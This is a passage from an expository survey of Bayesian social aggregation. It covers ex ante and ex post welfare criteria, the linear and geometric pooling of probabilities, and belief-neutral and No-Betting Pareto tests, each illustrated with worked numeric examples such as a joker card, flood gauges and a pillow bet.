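The principle also has a drawback, because Theorem 2 rules out the special concern for equality that the ex post criterion alone allows. Suppose that a fair coin decides between the two states in the earlier choice between m and m′. Both members prefer m on odds that everybody accepts, so the objective interim principle requires the planner to prefer m too, but the square-root planner chose m′. The planner must also measure utility on the scale revealed by the members' own gambles, and so adopt their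 attitudes to risk. Anyone who agrees with Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve that Teresa should give both boys the equal medicine has a reason to reject even this limited principle. The theorem therefore supports utilitarian planners, but not every planner that works ex post. Theorem 1 also rules out a special concern for equality, since it too requires the planner to add up utilities.

By Corollary 2, three conditions are equivalent under the assumptions of Theorem 2: the planner obeys the subjective interim principle, the planner obeys the full ex ante principle, and every member's probabilities for the traffic are the same as the planner's. The ordinary bridge shows how the planner can violate the first condition when the probabilities differ. If A and B knew that the winter would be calm, each would expect a utility of 4.8 from the bridge, so the subjective interim principle would require the planner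 to prefer it to no bridge. But their utilities in a calm winter add up to zero whichever way the traffic goes, so the planner is indifferent between the two.

In a 2016 working version of the paper, Mongin and Pivato rejected the first compromise because of spurious unanimity and called the second their preferred solution. In the published version, which is more even-handed, they treat spurious unanimity as a defect that one can weigh against the advantage of weights that vary with the state, and conclude that one must still choose between a mainly ex ante and a mainly ex post solution. They still see reasons to prefer Theorem 2 to earlier compromises on the ex post side.

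### What "objective" means here

In ordinary speech, an objective probability has some support in the world, such as the symmetry of a coin or a long series of records. In the theorems, a source is objective when everyone assigns it the same probabilities. The theorems would apply in the same way if the islanders and the mainlanders had all taken their probability of 1 in 4 from the same astrologer. Mongin and Pivato defend this usage by arguing that preferences alone can reveal whether people's probabilities coincide, but not where they come from.

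That is a fair defence of the label, but it weakens the case for the principle. A planner has good reason to accept the members' odds for storms if those odds rest on weather records, but much less if they rest on a shared mistake. Members can also arrive at the same number because each lacks information that another has. Theorem 2 requires the planner's q to equal the members' q however they arrived at it. If the planner's meteorologists put the chance of a storm at 1 in 2, the planner cannot use their forecast and also respect every preference that the members share about the weather.

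### Agreed odds that reveal nothing else

Besides common odds, the two theorems require the members to treat the sources as independent, so that A's probability for outward traffic and a storm is 0.6 × 1/4 = 0.15. Mongin (2017) explains in *Bayesian Decision Theory and Stochastic Independence* that this independence follows from the invariance of the members' interim preferences. If learning the direction of the traffic never changes how someone would bet on the weather, the direction carries no information about the weather for that person. The independence is informational, and it does not matter whether one thing causes the other.

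Suppose the second unknown is a slump on the mainland instead of a storm. B thinks people who lose their jobs there will cross to the island to look for work. B would think a slump more likely than not, and would bet on it, after learning that most of the traffic goes inward, but would bet against it after learning that most of the traffic goes outward. B's interim preferences are then not invariant, so neither theorem applies, even if everybody agrees on the overall chance of a slump.

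This is a serious restriction, because many of the facts people agree on are relevant to the ones they dispute. Economists who accept the same unemployment forecast, for example, will use it when they argue about house prices. A coin toss or a lottery draw meets the condition, but few public decisions depend on one. The impossibility result, however, does not require independence. In Proposition 3, the shared probabilities for the four states can take any positive values. The conflict between the criteria therefore also arises in cases that neither compromise covers.

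In a later paper, *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, Pivato and Tchouante (2024) find suitable sources of uncertainty within the disputed facts themselves. They use an idea that Henri Poincaré applied to roulette wheels. Gamblers can disagree considerably about how hard the croupier will spin the wheel and still agree that red and black are equally likely, because the colours alternate so finely.

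In the bridge example, the idea applies to the share of vehicles that go outward, written as a decimal. Suppose A's probability density for this share rises linearly from zero at 0 to its peak at 1, and B's falls linearly from the same peak at 0 to zero at 1. For A, the probability that more than half the vehicles go outward is then 3/4, and for B it is 1/4. They differ much less on the probability that a given decimal digit of the share is odd.

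| Digit after the decimal point | A's probability that it is odd | B's probability that it is odd |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Second | 0.505 | 0.495 |
| Third | 0.5005 | 0.4995 |

A prospect that depends on the sixth digit is practically a coin toss for both of them. Pivato and Tchouante apply the Pareto principle only to sequences of such prospects along which the disagreement about the odds shrinks towards zero. Under mild further conditions, the planner must again add the members' utilities, each with a weight that may be zero, but its beliefs remain unrestricted. New evidence about the traffic hardly affects the odds for the later digits, so this source is nearly independent of the dispute, and no separate assumption is needed to make it so. However, the model is more idealised, with infinitely many states and beliefs that spread probability smoothly over them. Real vehicles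 are counted in whole numbers, so a share of them has no meaningful sixth digit unless the traffic is heavy.

### Prospects that nobody will be offered

The theorems apply to a planner that can rank every possible block of numbers, including blocks no government will ever face. One such block gives A a utility of 1,000 if the traffic goes outward and a storm strikes, and changes nothing for anybody in any other state. Mongin and Pivato assume this unrestricted domain for mathematical simplicity, and they note that their methods also work for some narrower domains, including convex ones, in which any mixture of two available blocks is also available.

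The results still depend partly on the assumption. It lets each member's number change while everyone else's stays fixed, so the members' interests automatically differ enough for a conflict to arise, which Mongin's 1995 theorem required as a separate assumption. Real projects often tie people's interests together, and a planner with only one comparison to make can, as with h, choose weights and a probability to suit it. The results therefore matter most for a planner that must commit to one rule for many different choices, such as a finance ministry writing guidelines for public investment.

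Each member also cares only about his or her own number. If the numbers are amounts of money, this excludes members who care about one another. If they are utilities, an islander's number can include sympathy for the mainlanders, but then it is harder to believe that one number can vary freely while the other stays fixed.

Finally, every member must assign every state a positive probability. The model excludes a member who has learned that the traffic cannot go inward, because that member would be indifferent to what happens if it did.

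### The planner's unrestricted belief

Theorem 2's only restriction on the planner's probabilities for the two directions of traffic is that both must be positive. It would allow the planner to give outward traffic a probability of 0.999 because of a dream.

The planner can overrule the members even when they agree with one another. Suppose that A and B both give outward traffic a probability of 1 in 10. A different bridge would give each of them 10 if the traffic goes outward and −10 if it goes inward. Each expects 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 10 = −8, so both oppose the bridge. A planner that gives outward traffic a probability of 9 in 10 expects each of them to gain 8 and builds it. A and B have the same beliefs and interests, so their opposition is not spurious, yet the planner overrules them without violating any assumption of the theorem. Mongin and Pivato themselves point out that the members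 may all have the same probabilities and still differ from the planner.

The planner must therefore adopt the members' odds for storms when they agree, even if it has a better forecast. But it can use any odds for the traffic, even if the members agree and it has no evidence. This difference comes from where the model applies the interim principle, not from how well anyone knows the facts.

Theorem 2 does not determine p, and Pivato and Tchouante regard this as a merit. They argue that how to score outcomes is an ethical problem and what to believe is an epistemic one, so there is no reason to expect one theorem to solve both. Different ways of forming a collective belief suit different situations, depending for instance on whether the members have seen the same evidence. Separating the two problems is convincing, since a rule for weighing A's gains against B's losses should not also determine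 how likely the traffic is to go outward. But it means that Theorem 2 cannot justify any particular decision that depends on p. For the bridge that both members oppose, the justification depends on whether the planner has good grounds for its probability of 9 in 10.

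## Which probability the planner should use

The ex post criterion requires a probability for each state but doesn't specify what those probabilities should be. Mongin complained in 1997 that supporters of the criterion offered at best the reasonable but vague advice to take all relevant information into account. The choice of probabilities doesn't affect the evaluation of prospect h, but it does affect the evaluation of k, the bridge in L and most public projects.

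The planner could use its own beliefs or the best estimate that the available evidence supports. It could also combine the members' probabilities by a formula, which statisticians call pooling, or work out what the members would believe if each knew everything the others know. These answers sometimes coincide, since a well-informed planner may already hold the best estimate, but they differ when people have seen different evidence.

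### The planner's own belief

The simplest answer is for the planner to use its own probabilities, since a planner that obeys Savage's axioms has one for every state. The axioms don't fix these probabilities, so two officials can obey the axioms, score outcomes in the same way, serve the same members, and still disagree about whether to build a bridge.

In the handbook chapter, Mongin and Pivato describe a similar difficulty with another of Harsanyi's arguments. Harsanyi imagined an impartial observer who ranks societies without knowing which member he will be. If the observer thinks he is equally likely to be anyone, he ranks societies by average utility. But if he may form his own probabilities, each set of probabilities he might hold gives a different welfare function. Mongin and Pivato call this the problem of the "many impartial observers", and say that the argument has no definite conclusion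 without a reason to select one of them. The planner likewise needs a reason to select one set of probabilities, though its probabilities concern floods and traffic instead of its own identity.

A planner that consults only its own opinion also wastes evidence. In an example from Mongin, an urn contains many black balls and a few white ones. Suppose 1 ball in 10 is white. Two members each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. The planner sees neither ball and asks each member whether the total number of white balls drawn is more likely to be even or odd.

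A member who drew a white ball expects the other to have drawn a black one, so gives "even" a probability of 0.1. A member who drew a black ball gives it 0.9. If both answer "odd", the planner can infer that both drew white balls. The total is then two, which is even. Before asking, the planner gave "even" a probability of 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. The planner is now certain of "even", although both members still consider "odd" more likely.

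Mongin concludes that the members' probabilities can be valuable evidence, and that it is therefore a mistake to praise the ex post criterion for letting the planner do without them. He also concludes that the planner need not accept a probability judgement just because every member shares it.

The second conclusion depends on the members not talking to each other. If each heard the other's answer, each would work out that the other had also drawn a white ball. Both would switch to "even", and the planner could safely agree with them. Mongin conjectures that in more complicated cases no fixed number of such exchanges would be enough. He relates this to Robert Aumann's 1976 theorem that if two people start with the same probabilities, and their current probabilities are common knowledge, then their current probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge means that each person knows these probabilities,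 knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

### Linear pooling

Pooling gives every member's opinion some influence. Gilboa and colleagues wanted such a rule partly because they feared that, if there were no consistent way to combine people's beliefs and tastes, a ruling party might feel excused from representing anyone outside its own majority.

Their theorem uses a limited version of the Pareto principle. Call an event agreed if every member gives it the same probability, and call a prospect a lottery if its outcomes depend only on agreed events. The restricted condition is that if every member is indifferent between two lotteries, the planner must be too. Suppose that the members and the planner all maximise subjective expected utility, and that each of them can divide any event they think possible into less probable parts. The restricted condition then holds exactly when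 the planner's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities and its probability is

p(E) = a₁ · p₁(E) + a₂ · p₂(E) + … + aₙ · pₙ(E)

for every event E, where the weights a₁ to aₙ add up to 1. This is linear pooling.

The result about utilities is Harsanyi's theorem applied to lotteries. The result about probabilities is more surprising, because the formula covers disputed events even though the condition concerns only agreed ones. The proof begins with an event to which every member gives a probability of 1/2. Each member is then indifferent between getting x if the event happens and y if it doesn't, and getting y if it happens and x if it doesn't. The planner must be indifferent too, so unless it values x and y equally, it must also give the event a probability of 1/2.

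Suppose A gives two disputed events, F and G, a probability of 0.6 each, and B gives them 0.4 each. By a mathematical theorem, there is another event whose probability, for each member and for the planner, is halfway between the probabilities of F and "not G". For A this is (0.6 + 0.4)/2 = 1/2, and for B it is (0.4 + 0.6)/2 = 1/2. By the first step, the planner must also give this event 1/2, so it must consider F and G equally likely. The planner's probability for an event therefore depends only on the members' probabilities for it. A similar argument shows that the dependence is linear.

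The gentlemen disagree about who will win the duel, so it isn't a lottery in the required sense. Under the restriction, the planner therefore doesn't have to follow their shared wish to fight. The same is true of the bridge in L. The planner evaluates both prospects with its pooled probability instead.

The theorem does not specify the weights, and the outcome can depend on them. For example, the planner accepts the prospect k if A's opinion has more weight than B's, and rejects it if A's has less.

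The weights can even be negative. With weights of 2 on A's probability and −1 on B's, the planner would give state 1 a probability of 2 × 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.8, which is higher than either member's. Gilboa and colleagues point out that stronger conditions rule out negative weights. One is that the planner must think one event more probable than another whenever every member does. According to Mongin, under Savage's axioms this condition amounts to linear pooling without negative weights. But the urn is a counterexample to the condition.

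### A joker that both members think unlikely

Mongin and Pivato use a similar example to challenge the theorem directly. Somebody draws a card from a well-shuffled pack that contains one joker. Alice learns privately that the card is not black, Bob learns privately that it is not red, and they don't talk to each other.

| | Red card | Joker | Black card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both members at first | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
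| Alice, who knows it isn't black | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Bob, who knows it isn't red | 0 | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| Average of Alice and Bob | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.48 |
| What they know together | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Alice can exclude the black cards, so her probability for the joker rises from 0.02 to 0.02/0.51, or about 0.04. Bob can exclude the red cards, so his rises by the same amount. Both would rather bet on an ordinary card than on the joker, and they will split any winnings equally. "Joker" is an agreed event, so the restricted Pareto condition requires the planner to prefer the bet on an ordinary card. But the card is neither black nor red, so it must be the joker, and that bet is certain to lose.

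Mongin and Pivato call this complementary ignorance because each member lacks information the other has. Unlike in the duel, Alice and Bob want exactly the same thing and agree on the relevant probabilities.

Linear pooling gives the right answer if the planner averages the members' original probabilities and then updates the result with what it has learnt. But before it can update, the planner has to deduce from Alice's and Bob's current probabilities that the card is the joker, and once it knows that, it doesn't need an average.

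Another defence is that the rule was meant only for people's original probabilities, the ones they hold before they acquire private information. Mongin and Pivato reply that the line between original and updated probabilities is partly a matter of convention. The opinions that matter in public decisions nearly always reflect things people have learnt. They think it more useful to ask whether the planner can work out from a member's probabilities what that member has learnt.

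It can with Alice and Bob, because each gives one colour a probability of zero. Pivato and Tchouante add that a planner who knows the members' beliefs well enough to apply the restricted condition also knows enough to combine such information. This argument is convincing when people's information rules out possibilities. But most evidence only makes possibilities more or less likely, and the planner can't infer such evidence from people's beliefs as easily.

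### Geometric pooling

A different formula gets the card right. In geometric pooling, the planner multiplies the members' probabilities for a state, after raising each to the power of that member's weight, and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. With two members and equal weights, the probability of a state is proportional to the square root of the product of their probabilities:

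- red card: √(0.96 × 0) = 0
- joker: √(0.04 × 0.04) = 0.04
- black card: √(0 × 0.96) = 0

These add up to 0.04, so after rescaling the joker has probability 0.04/0.04 = 1. Any other positive weights would give the same answer.

The weighted geometric mean succeeds whenever the members start with the same probabilities and each then learns only that certain states are impossible. Each member's new probabilities are proportional to the old ones, with zeros for the states he or she has excluded. Their weighted geometric mean is also proportional to the old probabilities, with zeros for every state that anyone has excluded. Rescaled to sum to one, it gives exactly the probabilities that someone with all the members' information would hold.

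However, the planner has to ask about the right states. If it asked Alice and Bob only for the probability that the card was the joker, both would answer 0.04, and geometric pooling would also give 0.04. In the urn example, both members give "even" a probability of 0.1, and so does their geometric mean. The formula gives the right answer of 1 only if the planner asks for a probability for each combination of colours the two might have drawn. Each member's answer would then reveal the colour of their own ball, so the planner might as well ask what everybody saw and skip the formula.

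Geometric pooling also lets any member with a positive weight veto an outcome by giving it probability zero, because the whole product is then zero. If Alice has misheard and the card is black, the planner will still be certain that it is the joker. Linear pooling would have given black a probability of 0.48, so although it obscures what members know, it also protects the planner against their mistakes.

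### Averaging before or after the news

The two formulas also behave differently when everyone hears the same news. A pooling rule is externally Bayesian if pooling the members' probabilities and then updating gives the same result as updating each member's probabilities and then pooling. Updating here means setting the probability of the states that the news excludes to zero and scaling up the probabilities of the rest in proportion.

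Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, uses another version of the duel to show that linear pooling lacks this property. The first gentleman would win if he is stronger, and the second would win if he is stronger or has a better weapon. The first gentleman gives these three states probabilities of 0.85, 0.05 and 0.1, and the second gives them 0.15, 0.15 and 0.7. Both then learn that neither has a better weapon.

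| Probability that the first gentleman would win | Before the news | After the news |
|---|---|---|
| First gentleman | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Second gentleman | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Average, taken before the news and then updated | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Average of their updated probabilities | – | 0.72 |
| Geometric pooling, in either order | 0.50 | 0.805 |

The averages before the news are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. A planner that updates these averages on the news gives the first gentleman a chance of 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83. If it instead waits for the gentlemen to update and then averages their new opinions, it gets 0.72.

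The difference affects the decision. In this version the second gentleman doesn't mind dying, and the planner's average utility from the duel is 0.5 if the first gentleman wins and −2 if the second does. The planner therefore prefers a duel when the first gentleman's chance of winning is above 0.8. It would choose the duel if it updated its earlier average, but refuse if it averaged again. Dietrich adds that the example ignores the obvious reasons against duels.

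A planner that averages the members' beliefs again after every piece of news can therefore make a plan, learn exactly what the plan allowed for, and then abandon it. Hammond argued for the ex post criterion on the grounds that a planner should not do this, so anyone who accepts his argument has a reason to reject linear pooling of the members' current beliefs. Dietrich also warns that people could influence the planner's choices by delaying information, and that letting the weights depend on the members' preferences wouldn't solve the problem unless one member's beliefs had all the weight.

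Hammond seems to have recognised this early. In the interview with Mongin, he recalls a seminar that Michael Bacharach gave at Oxford, probably around 1970, on externally Bayesian ways to combine probabilities. Shortly afterwards, Hammond wrote to Bacharach that one should average the logarithms of people's probabilities instead of the probabilities themselves, which amounts to a weighted geometric mean.

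Dietrich proves that a planner that wants to be consistent over time has little choice about how to combine the members' utilities and probabilities. Suppose the planner maximises expected utility, updates in the standard way when everybody learns the same thing, and never changes its preferences abruptly when the members' preferences change slightly. Suppose it also respects unanimity, at least when the members agree on the probability of every event. If there are at least three states, it must take a weighted sum of the members' utilities and pool their probabilities geometrically. With only two states, the conditions also permit linear pooling.

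This theorem's Pareto condition is weaker than Gilboa and colleagues', which applies whenever the members agree about the events that matter for the choice. Alice and Bob agree about the joker but not about the colours, so Dietrich's condition doesn't require the planner to follow their shared preference.

### The same opinions from different evidence

Dietrich's updating condition concerns news that everyone hears. When members have private information, their probabilities alone may not be enough to set the planner's. Suppose that two members of a town each give a flood this season a probability of 0.5. One then reads a river gauge and the other a rain gauge. Each gauge reads high 8 times in 10 when a flood is coming and 2 times in 10 when it isn't, and the gauges' errors are independent. Both gauges read high, so each member now gives a flood a probability of 0.8.

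Someone who had seen both members' readings would give a flood a probability of 0.8²/(0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.64/0.68, or about 0.94. Linear and geometric pooling of the members' beliefs both give 0.8. Suppose moving out for the season lowers each member's utility by 9 but spares each a loss of 10 if there is a flood. Both members will want to stay, because at 0.8 the expected loss from staying is 8, which is less than 9. On the combined evidence they should leave, because the expected loss from staying is about 9.4.

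If they had both read the same gauge, however, 0.8 would be correct and they should stay. Because the members report the same probabilities in both cases, no formula that uses only those probabilities can be right in both, so the planner also has to know where the opinions came from.

Geometric pooling would give 0.94 if the planner asked about states that included both readings, but the members would again have to reveal what they had seen. Mongin and Pivato conclude from the card example that collective beliefs should reflect where people's beliefs come from and what justifies them, as well as the beliefs themselves. The gauge example supports this conclusion and also shows that a weaker Pareto condition alone doesn't solve the problem. If the states include "flood" and "no flood" but not the readings, the members agree on every probability, and even Dietrich's condition requires the planner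 to let them stay.

Mongin and Pivato also describe two attempts to handle private information by limiting the ex ante principle further. Klaus Nehring in 2004, and Christopher Chambers and Takashi Hayashi in 2014, applied it only where it is common knowledge that every member prefers one prospect to another. If the planner also obeys statewise dominance, the members must still have started with the same probabilities for the events that are common knowledge, so the original impossibility holds in a milder form.

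### Leaving beliefs to a separate inquiry

Some recent work no longer tries to derive the planner's probability and its welfare function together. Pivato and Tchouante describe the result of Pivato's *Bayesian social aggregation with accumulating evidence* (2022) as similar to Theorem 2 of the 2019 paper, which leaves the planner's beliefs about disputed facts open. This suggests that, despite its title, the 2022 paper does not derive the planner's belief from evidence.

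Pivato and Tchouante's paper contains a separate theorem about beliefs. It applies to prospects with only two possible outcomes, when everyone agrees which is better. If the planner follows the members' unanimous preferences about such prospects, and everyone maximises expected utility, the planner's probability must be a weighted average of the members'. The theorem doesn't restrict how the planner weighs one member's gains against another's losses, so the planner can accept or reject it without changing its ethics. But Alice and Bob's two bets have this form, so a planner that accepted the theorem would again give the joker a probability of 0.04. The theorem is therefore more plausible for people who have the same evidence and interpret it differently.

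*Robust Social Planning* (Mudekereza, 2025) considers a planner worried that all the members' beliefs are distorted. Each member has a set of probabilities they find plausible. The paper finds that a planner that adds utilities adopts a single member's belief rather than spreading its trust among the members. The planner is averse to mixtures, which it regards as statistical artefacts with less content than the models they combine. For example, if one forecaster's model gives a flood a probability of 0.1 and another's gives 0.9, an equal mixture gives 0.5, which neither model supports.

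Averaging becomes possible again in his framework if the members' tastes differ, their sets of plausible probabilities overlap, and the sets have a suitable shape. The planner then gives more weight to members with smaller sets, out of respect for their confidence. But a small set may reflect stubbornness as easily as good evidence, and the planner can't tell which without examining the evidence. The finding also doesn't show which member's belief is most accurate.

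A planner may also hold a set of probabilities instead of a single one. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) restates a theorem by Danan and colleagues that if the planner follows shared preferences only where tastes agree, each probability in its set must be a weighted average of probabilities that the members hold.

### Whose evidence is good

The flood gauge example supports using the best estimate based on all the available evidence, including whatever the planner can learn from the members. This estimate uses the members' combined information and anything else the planner knows. It also explains when the other answers work. The planner's own belief is good enough if the planner is well informed. Linear pooling is a sensible compromise among people who have seen much the same evidence and may have made mistakes, and geometric pooling suits people who hear the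 same news and have to keep to a plan.

Evidence doesn't always support a single estimate, however. Pivato and Tchouante doubt that objective probabilities exist for unique future events such as a war or a financial crisis in 2060. Under the principle of insufficient reason, the planner treats all the possibilities as equally likely when it has no evidence favouring any of them. For the bridge in L, this gives an influx a probability of 1/2 if the possibilities are "influx" and "trickle", but 2/3 if "influx" is split into "factories" and "holidaymakers". The bridge's total utility was −15 with an influx and 5 with a trickle, so the planner would refuse it with either probability, but a closer decision could depend on how the possibilities are divided.

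People can disagree about how good the evidence is, even when there is plenty of it. In the earlier flood barrier example, the planner builds if the chance of a flood is above 0.08. Suppose a hydrologist puts the chance at 0.1 and an experienced boatman puts it at 0.01. If the planner averages their estimates, it builds only if it gives the hydrologist more than 7/9 of the weight.

The planner could ask the two members of the town how much weight the hydrologist deserves. If one says 0.9 and the other 0.6, the average is 0.75. The chance of a flood is then 0.0775, and the planner doesn't build. But if the planner trusts the first member's judgement of forecasters slightly more, and weights the two answers 0.6 and 0.4, the hydrologist's weight is 0.78. The chance of a flood is then 0.0802, and the planner builds. To defend those weights, the planner needs a view about which member is better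 at judging forecasters, and the members may disagree about that too.

Restricting which beliefs count meets the same difficulty. In *Utilitarian Aggregation with Heterogeneous Beliefs* (2021), Billot and Qu count unanimity only when it holds for beliefs that society can consider reasonable, and they again derive linear pooling. If the hydrologist and the boatman each consider the other's estimate unreasonable, somebody still has to decide which estimates to admit.

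A long record of both forecasters' predictions could settle the matter, if everyone accepted it as a test. But the boatman may say that the river has behaved differently since the town built a weir, so the old years are a poor guide to the next one. The planner then has to judge whether he is right about this before using the record to decide how far to trust him.

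## Bets, financial markets and feared hazards

A planner can sometimes judge a choice without deciding which forecaster to trust. When two people bet against each other, it may be enough to know that they can't both be right. Economists have used this idea to judge speculation in financial markets, where people trade because they disagree about the future. A town's fear of a hazard that experts consider harmless is harder to judge, because the residents all agree and only the planner thinks differently.

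### The pillow bet

*A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs* (Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong, 2014) describes a bet between two economists, Joe Stiglitz and Bob Wilson, about whether a pillow was filled with natural down. Joe thought the probability was 0.9, and Bob thought it was 0.1. The loser would pay the winner $100. They could find out only by cutting the pillow open, which would ruin it, and the winner would pay $50 for a new one.

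| | Natural down | Artificial filling |
|---|---|---|
| Joe | +$50 | −$100 |
| Bob | −$100 | +$50 |
| Total | −$50 | −$50 |

Each man expected to gain 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 100 = $35. But whoever is right, together they end up poorer by the price of a pillow, much as A and B did with the earlier prospect h. If they were betting for fun, the fun might have been worth $50 to them, and a planner could ask whether it was. If each bet only because he expected to win, at least one of them was overconfident.

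Brunnermeier and colleagues assume that the planner knows some beliefs are distorted but doesn't know the correct probability. The planner therefore evaluates each option under every mixture of the members' beliefs. In the pillow example, this means using every probability from 0.1 to 0.9 that the filling is natural down. One option is belief-neutral inferior to another if its expected total welfare is no higher under any of these mixtures and lower under at least one. With equal weights, and if neither man minds risk, the bet lowers expected total welfare by $50 under every mixture.

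This test is slightly broader than statewise dominance. If Joe's dollars count 2.2 times as much as Bob's, the weighted total is +10 with natural down and −170 with an artificial filling, so the bet is no longer worse in both states. It is still inferior, because even at Joe's 0.9 probability of natural down, the expected total is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 170 = −8. A planner who put that probability at 0.99 would allow the bet. If Joe's weight is more than about 2.4 times Bob's, the expected total is positive under Joe's belief and the test gives no ranking.

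A second version of the criterion needs no weights. An option is belief-neutral Pareto inefficient if, under every mixture, some alternative would raise at least one member's expected utility and lower nobody's. The alternative can differ from one mixture to another. By Joe's belief, the bet gives him an expected $35 and costs Bob an expected $85, so both would do better if Bob gave Joe $80 and they left the pillow alone. By Bob's belief, both would do better if Joe gave Bob $80 instead. Neither man would agree to pay, so this version shows that the bet is wasteful but doesn't provide a replacement that both would accept. Brunnermeier and colleagues prefer leaving the pillow and the money where they are, because that is efficient under every mixture.

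They also use the bet to revise the libertarian rule that people may do as they like if they don't harm others. In their version, a person must judge the harm he does by his own beliefs. Joe expects to gain $35 by costing Bob $85, so he believes he is doing more harm than good, and the same goes for Bob. They call this harm an externality, though they say in a footnote that one of the three disagrees with this use of the word. A stronger objection is that Bob agreed to the bet, and the usual rule concerns harm to people who haven't agreed to it.

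### Where mixtures are enough, and where they aren't

The criterion can also apply when nobody is betting. Suppose ten motorists know that exactly one of them will crash this year, and each puts his own chance at 1 in 100. Wearing a seat belt causes 1 unit of harm through discomfort and prevents 50 units in a crash, so each expects it to prevent only 0.5 units, and nobody wears one. Whoever crashes, compulsory belts would cause the group 10 units of harm and prevent 50. Brunnermeier and colleagues discuss seat-belt laws and capital requirements for banks in this way. The result depends on the total number of crashes, which everyone accepts and which limits the beliefs the planner has to consider.

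Nielsen gives an example in *Rational Overconfidence and Social Security*. A king has three sons, and each is sure that a neighbouring princess will choose him. She will marry the suitor she likes best among those who come, and her father will feed the others to a dragon. If the king follows his sons' preferences, he sends all three and two of them die, whereas if he looks at outcomes, he sends exactly one, whatever he believes about which son she would prefer.

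Nielsen applies the same reasoning to compulsory pensions. People with the same data disagree about how wealthy they will be in old age, so some save too little and others too much. The government can set a minimum that helps those who save too little, and can justify it with the long-run frequencies that everyone accepts, without claiming to forecast better than anyone else. This argument requires those frequencies to remain a good guide, whereas the king only needs to know the rules of the contest.

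A small change to the pillow bet makes the belief-neutral criterion inconclusive. Suppose Bob thinks the pillow contains poison, again with a probability of 0.9, and that removing a poisonous pillow is worth $100 to him on top of his winnings. The total is still −$50 if Joe is right, but +$100 if Bob is. The expected total is −$35 by Joe's belief and +$85 by Bob's. Brunnermeier and colleagues advise the planner not to intervene in such cases, so the bet goes ahead. A planner with its own probability would stop the bet if it put the chance of poison below 1/3.

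The mixtures can also all be wrong, because the criterion cannot detect a mistake that every member shares. It fails in the earlier card game, where every mixture of Alice's and Bob's beliefs gives the joker a probability of only 0.04, so the losing bet on an ordinary card would count as belief-neutral superior. Brunnermeier and colleagues mostly set private information aside and focus on people who misread the same evidence. A planner therefore has to find out why the members disagree before using their criterion.

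Investment choices can sometimes be evidence of distorted beliefs. People tend to invest heavily in their own employer or in companies close to their profession, and to lose money by doing so. They can't be insuring themselves against risks to their job, since that would mean investing elsewhere, and if they had inside knowledge, they would make money on average. Distorted belief is the most likely remaining explanation.

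### Trades that a shared belief could justify

Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, are more reluctant to set aside what the members want. By their definition, one option No-Betting Pareto dominates another if it meets two conditions:

- Every member whom the choice affects prefers it by his or her own belief.
- There is a single probability for each state under which all of them would still prefer it.

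The shared probability is hypothetical, and nobody has to hold it.

In one example, Agnes has an idea for a company that will either make $10 million or lose the $1 million invested in it. She puts the chance of success at 0.9 but won't risk her own money. Barry puts it at only 0.3 but doesn't mind risk, and he offers the $1 million in return for half the profit. His expected gain is 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 1 = $0.8 million. Their estimates differ widely, but the deal passes because any shared probability of success above 1/6 would give both of them a reason to go ahead.

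Ann and Bill each bet their only dollar on whether oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year. Ann thinks the chance is 2/3 and Bill thinks it is 1/3, so each expects to turn $1 into $1.33. The bet favors Ann only if the probability is above 1/2 and Bill only if it is below, so no shared probability would justify it.

This holds for every pure bet, meaning a redistribution of money among people who each started with an amount that was the same in every state. Someone who is averse or indifferent to risk can prefer a gamble to a certain sum only if the gamble has a higher expected value. For everyone to prefer the bet using the same probability, everyone's expected amount would have to rise, which is impossible because betting creates no money.

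Gilboa and colleagues also prove that a shared probability exists exactly when, for every way of weighting the members' utilities, the weighted total rises in at least one state. A trade therefore fails the second condition if, for even one set of weights, the total rises in no state. The prospect k fails because the weighted total is zero in both states when A's utility has a weight of 19 and B's a weight of 20.

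Applied to the earlier prospects and the two pillows, with equal weights and the status quo as the alternative, the criteria give these results.

| Option | Total in each state | Belief-neutral criterion | No-Betting Pareto | Planner with its own probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g | 10, 10 | Better | Better | Accepts |
| h | −5, −5 | Worse | No ranking | Refuses |
| k | 1, −1 | No ranking | No ranking | Accepts if state 1 is likelier than state 2 |
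| Pillow bet | −50, −50 | Worse | No ranking | Refuses |
| Poisonous pillow | −50, 100 | No ranking | No ranking | Accepts if the chance of poison is above 1/3 |

No-Betting Pareto never ranks the status quo above a bet, because it could do so only if the people betting preferred the status quo. Its only effect is that everyone wanting a trade is no longer enough to show that the trade is good. A planner therefore can't use it to decide whether to permit the pillow bet.

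An advantage of the test is that nobody needs to know the members' beliefs. For example, a financial authority could ask whether any single forecast would justify both sides of a trade between two pension funds. The drawback is that the forecast may be absurd. In a variant of the pillow bet from *Belief-Consistent-Pareto Dominance* (Qu, 2017), Alice and Bob agree that there is 1 chance in 10 that the pillow is a valuable limited edition, in which case opening the package earns each of them $30. Otherwise they have to cut it open, and one loses $100 while the other wins $10. They disagree about which of them will lose, and each expects to gain $1.

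The bet passes the No-Betting test because both could expect to gain if they shared the belief that a limited edition has a probability of 0.7. But both are sure that the probability is 0.1, which gives them a combined expected loss of $75. Qu therefore requires the shared probability to match the members' own wherever they already agree. Gilboa and colleagues prefer not to add this requirement, because once it is clear that someone is mistaken, everyone may be. Qu's rule seems better for this pillow, since the bet is justified only by a probability that nobody believes. However, the rule requires the planner to know the members' beliefs, and it would fail in the joker case, where the probability they agreed on was wrong.

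Gilboa and Samuelson argue in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity* that the No-Betting test may also be too strict for people who have no definite probabilities. Suppose one farmer will earn 2 if the season is wet and nothing if it is dry, and another will earn the reverse. Both think the chance of a wet season is somewhere between 0.3 and 0.7, and both judge a prospect by its lowest expected value over that range. Each farmer's crop is then worth 0.6 to him. If they pool their earnings and split them equally, each gets 1 for certain, which both prefer. But no single probability of a wet season gives both crops an expected value below 1, so the test treats this sensible insurance like a bet.

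### Restricting financial markets

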